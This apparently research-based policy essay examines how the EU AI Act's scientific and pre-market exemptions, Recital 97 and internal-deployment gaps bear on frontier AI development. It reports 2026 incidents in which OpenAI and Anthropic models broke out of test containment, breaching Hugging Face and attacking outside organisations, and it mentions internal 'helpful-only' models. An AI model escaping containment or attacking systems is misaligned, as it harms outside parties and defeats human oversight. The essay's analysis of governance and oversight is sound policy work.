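Wernick and Meding make the opposite complaint in a paper whose earlier version was titled *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*. Major machine learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models so that others can check the results. If publication ends an exemption, a small laboratory could face the same duties as Google or Anthropic, including risk management and documentation throughout the system's life. Fines can reach €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules and €35 million for prohibited practices.

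Wernick and Meding concede that regulators are unlikely to make universities a priority. They expect the damage to come from cautious legal departments that advise against publishing, though nobody has yet measured this effect. Bizzaro and Napolitano find a precedent in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, whose special rules for research have often created more paperwork than freedom, particularly for small institutions.

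Both complaints can be true, because a company with good lawyers can exploit the same vague boundary that frightens a university team away from publishing. Wernick and Meding accept part of Colonna's argument. They want clearer protection for academic publication without giving companies a new way to escape their duties, and they propose giving research institutions the same concessions as small firms. Meszaros and colleagues would add transparency requirements for research projects with private partners. That seems a sensible condition for a wider exemption, because outsiders could then see which projects are presented as science.

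### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It replaced Article 2(2), on certain regulated products, and Article 2(7), on data protection, and added Article 2(13), on overlaps with product law. It did not change Article 2(6) or 2(8).

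An amendment to the AI Act widened the scope for real-world testing. Article 60 used to cover only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and border control. It now also covers AI in products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets Member States allow tests of AI in other products, including aircraft, under national frameworks that keep the rules on consent.

The amending law also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It is unsettled how far the scientific-purpose exemption covers research on banned systems. Wernick and Meding think the exemption leaves very little room for such research, and that scientists who study a banned system built elsewhere could be liable for using it. For child sexual abuse material, a recital in the amending law protects legitimate testing of whether a system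 complies with the ban, where national law provides a defence. The emotion-recognition ban has no comparable recital.

The main high-risk duties have moved to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The company that licensed the university's model therefore has another year before most of its duties begin.

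Researchers are still waiting for official guidance on the exemptions. The Commission recognised the need for guidance when it proposed the amendments in November 2025. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, its plan for the Act's guidelines, it acknowledges requests for help with Article 2(6) and 2(8), especially in pre-clinical research and product development. It has since published guidelines on transparency, as RAPS reports in *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act*, and draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

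## Does the exemption leave frontier AI development unreviewed?

A frontier developer that pays for its own research does not need to undergo review by Horizon Europe's ethics experts. It can also finish a powerful model and use it inside the company for months before the AI Act clearly applies. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

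Companies now use such models to build the next ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. OpenAI wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had one. Internal versions can also be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can change company code or start training runs.

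### Four ways to bring internal use under the Act

Article 2(1), which sets out whom the AI Act applies to, doesn't mention internal deployment. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds four readings of the article that would include it.

The most natural reading relies on "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. A Californian company that gives its Paris engineers an in-house coding agent has arguably done that. Another reading treats the same step as placing on the market. Placing on the market requires a commercial activity, but Pistillo argues that the activity need not be a sale, because another EU regulation uses the phrase for goods that a trader uses in its own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. Pistillo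 has doubts about this reading, which strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between the two terms.

The other readings depend on where people use the system or its results. The Act applies to deployers in the EU, and a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, so the Paris office could qualify. The Act also applies to foreign providers and deployers when someone in the EU uses the system's output. If a system in California produced a better training method and the Paris staff adopted it, the Act might apply.

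### Recital 97

All of this works better for AI systems than for models, but the duties that matter most to a frontier developer apply to models. This is why the first objection Pistillo considers is the carve-out for general-purpose models that a developer uses in research before placing them on the market.

Pistillo's main answer relies on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model needs software, tools and permissions before it can do much work, and these make it part of an AI system. Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be perverse, because the Act would apply to a company's weaker internal systems but not to its strongest.

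But Recital 97 also says the duties for models do not apply to a developer's own model used in "purely internal processes", provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this only in a footnote, although it is probably the best argument against the memo's conclusion. A developer could argue that research on next year's model is not essential to anything it sells today.

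The recital then says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This supports Pistillo's argument, because the strongest internal models will usually be in that class. But the recital also repeats that a model used only for research, development and prototyping before release is not a general-purpose model under the Act, so it could not be a general-purpose model with systemic risk either.

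A lot therefore depends on whether a company that speeds up its research with a model is still researching that model or only using it. "Using" seems more accurate, because an engineer who has the model write training code every day is not studying the model. But the wording fits both descriptions, and no court has decided the question.

The pre-market exemption is a weaker objection. Pistillo reads it as covering only the work before any deployment, including use by the developer's own staff. It remains unclear which steps of that work it covers, from planning to the final rounds of training.

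### The comparison with chemicals law

The third objection concerns the scientific-purpose exemption. Because the Act does not define the exemption's key terms, Pistillo borrows definitions of scientific and product-oriented research from REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research is scientific work related to developing a product or further developing a substance, and may take place in a pilot plant or even in full-scale production.

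Pistillo derives two tests from this, scale and purpose. Training a small model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would be scientific, as would most work on how a model's internal computations function. Finding ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented, as would most research aimed at making the next model more capable.

The comparison is weakest on scale. Chemicals law sets a threshold of one tonne, and nobody has set an equivalent for AI. Large projects can also be pure science. As Pistillo acknowledges, about 3,000 authors signed one experiment's paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson. EU data protection law has no test of scale, and its broad concept of scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to judge, because a new learning method may begin as an academic question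 and end up as the basis of a commercial model.

OpenAI's recent mathematics shows how the tests might work. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Proving theorems for publication is clearly a scientific use, but the exemption also depends on why OpenAI built the model. If it trained a general model that is good at proofs, and intends to sell that model or use it for product development, science was not the sole purpose. A model built and used only for mathematics could qualify. OpenAI knows why it built the model, but the Act has no procedure that requires a company to claim the exemption and give its reasons.

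### A model trained in California

Suppose a company trains a model in California and uses it there to speed up AI research. As long as the model, its users and its results all stay outside the EU, none of the four readings applies. The model is outside the Act because of geography, so narrowing the research exemption would not bring it in.

If the company then releases the model in the EU, the Act clearly applies. The company has to account for risks that arose during development, but by then it may have used the model for months.

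If the company never sells the model but lets its EU staff use it, the system probably comes under the Act. That may change little, because AI research is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. The duties to assess severe risks and protect the model from theft come from the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and whether those rules apply depends on how the dispute over Recital 97 is resolved.

If the company never releases the model and only Californian staff use it, the system could come under the Act only through its output, for example if the company sent the model's research results to a European office. Few duties would apply in that case too. A successor model would have to comply once it went on sale in the EU, even though the model that helped design it was never sold there.

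### What the Act requires for the most powerful models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk, meaning that it could cause serious harm on a large scale. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will be reached. Notification can therefore come before training ends, but it is not a request for permission to build the model.

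Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, applies these duties along the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Signatories commit to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must also report how they use the model to build or evaluate other models. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

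Most of this work takes place inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a provider should divide four tasks among its people: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance. Under the Code, outside evaluators should also test many models, with exceptions.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It can also order corrective measures, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Rules in force since 10 August cover how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according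 to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The unit with the new powers has modest resources. The Next Web put its staff at 36 people. A panel of 60 outside scientists advises it, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can vote by simple majority to send an alert that allows the AI Office to investigate a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

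This is real outside scrutiny, but it differs from an ethics appraisal. Horizon Europe's experts read a plan before the project is funded and can require changes. The AI Office mostly examines what a company has already built, and the company first judges for itself whether to continue. The AI Office looks for severe, large-scale risks, which Horizon Europe's ethics form hardly covers, but nobody asks a private developer whether its research has an acceptable aim.

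### Gaps in the EU and US rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules with two state laws and a federal bill in the United States, as they stood in January 2026. They found that all four could let internal systems escape the intended oversight.

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What regulators learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, except for purely scientific AI | The company's general safety framework and any serious incidents; a detailed report only when the model goes on the market |
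| California's SB 53 | Yes, but key terms such as "extensively" have no definition | Summaries every quarter; incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined terms | Summaries every quarter; incidents within 72 hours; which developers exist, through registration |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation bill | Enforcement applies only to systems released externally | Code, data and model weights on request, if the regulator knows which company to ask |

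Unclear scope is one gap, and timing is another. A public model comes in versions, but a company can retrain an internal one continuously and connect it to other systems. The EU requires a new assessment after a "material" change, but Kwon and Casper point out that the provider decides what counts as material.

The third gap is a lack of information. Customers, journalists and researchers notice when a public model behaves badly, but they can't see how an internal one behaves. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to begin oversight but need oversight to obtain the information. The AI Office's power to demand documents helps only partly, since officials must first know what to ask about.

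### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 first tested the EU's powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. Both incidents happened while the companies were testing their models, so they arose in development, not from customers' use or ordinary internal work.

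The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, the day before its enforcement powers began (ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). In September it confirmed its first requests for information, on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the recipients (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the breaches, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

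The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, confirms that the Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, any effect on the EU, and the changes they had since made to their risk assessment and security. The scientific panel contributed questions.

It is less clear that the Commission could impose a fine. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, Stanciuc reports. But lawyers say the research exemption covers testing, as Constantin notes. The answer may depend on whether the models the companies were testing were already on the EU market. If a model was, the pre-market exemption no longer applies, and the duty to manage its risks lasts for its whole life. If the company had not yet released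 the model, the Commission would have a harder case.

The chemicals comparison supports the Commission's position, because a test that ends up inside another company's computers has not stayed in controlled conditions. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made a similar point about the Hugging Face breach in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), saying that it happened "in a real system, not a laboratory".

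By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg expected them that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### The case for leaving development alone

Universities would suffer if the exemption disappeared for everyone. Before the EU adopted the Act, Eindhoven University of Technology's *Finding the balance between ethics and innovation in AI* reported that nearly all the university's AI research would count as high-risk, under rules that a university could hardly meet. This is a good argument against reviewing all research, but a poor one against reviewing only models above a very high computing threshold, which few universities could afford to train.

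Product law gives developers a better defence, but it assumes that prototypes stay in the laboratory. Product rules start at the market because that is usually where the public is exposed to a product's dangers, and developers must be free to build faulty prototypes to find the faults. A company cannot learn whether its model will try to escape a test environment without first having a model that might. In the summer of 2026, however, people outside the laboratory were exposed to the dangers during testing.

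Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said on 9 October 2026 that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). For these incidents, the rules are adequate only if the Act applies to testing, which the lawyers dispute.

### Proposals for outside review

In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*. They want developers to keep models with hacking abilities disconnected from the internet by default. They also propose creating an international body to set containment standards and requiring companies to report every security incident in which containment fails. These measures would apply during development, whoever funds it, but none would require approval before training starts.

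The EU's ethics advisers are also cautious about new procedures. In *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's joint statement of 16 November, the European Group on Ethics and the Commission's chief scientific advisers call for Europe to evaluate AI independently of the companies that build it. They also want stronger testing for high-risk and highly autonomous uses, but they would achieve much of this by enforcing the AI Act and other existing laws.

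Drug trials face stricter review. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols to the US regulator before testing begins, and that nuclear inspectors work on site. In an AI equivalent, a reviewer would read the plan for a large training run, including the containment measures, before the run starts.

Kwon and Casper's own findings suggest one reply. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, whereas an internal model keeps changing, so approval of the original plan could soon be out of date. Reviewers also cannot know in advance everything a model will be able to do. A single approval is therefore inadequate, but reviewers could still assess the containment plan first and conduct further reviews as the model changes.

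Jurisdiction is the harder problem, because an EU reviewer could not stop a training run in California. The EU could, however, require companies to show evidence of an earlier independent review before selling a model in Europe. This would put pressure on companies that want European customers, but not on a company that uses its model only internally.
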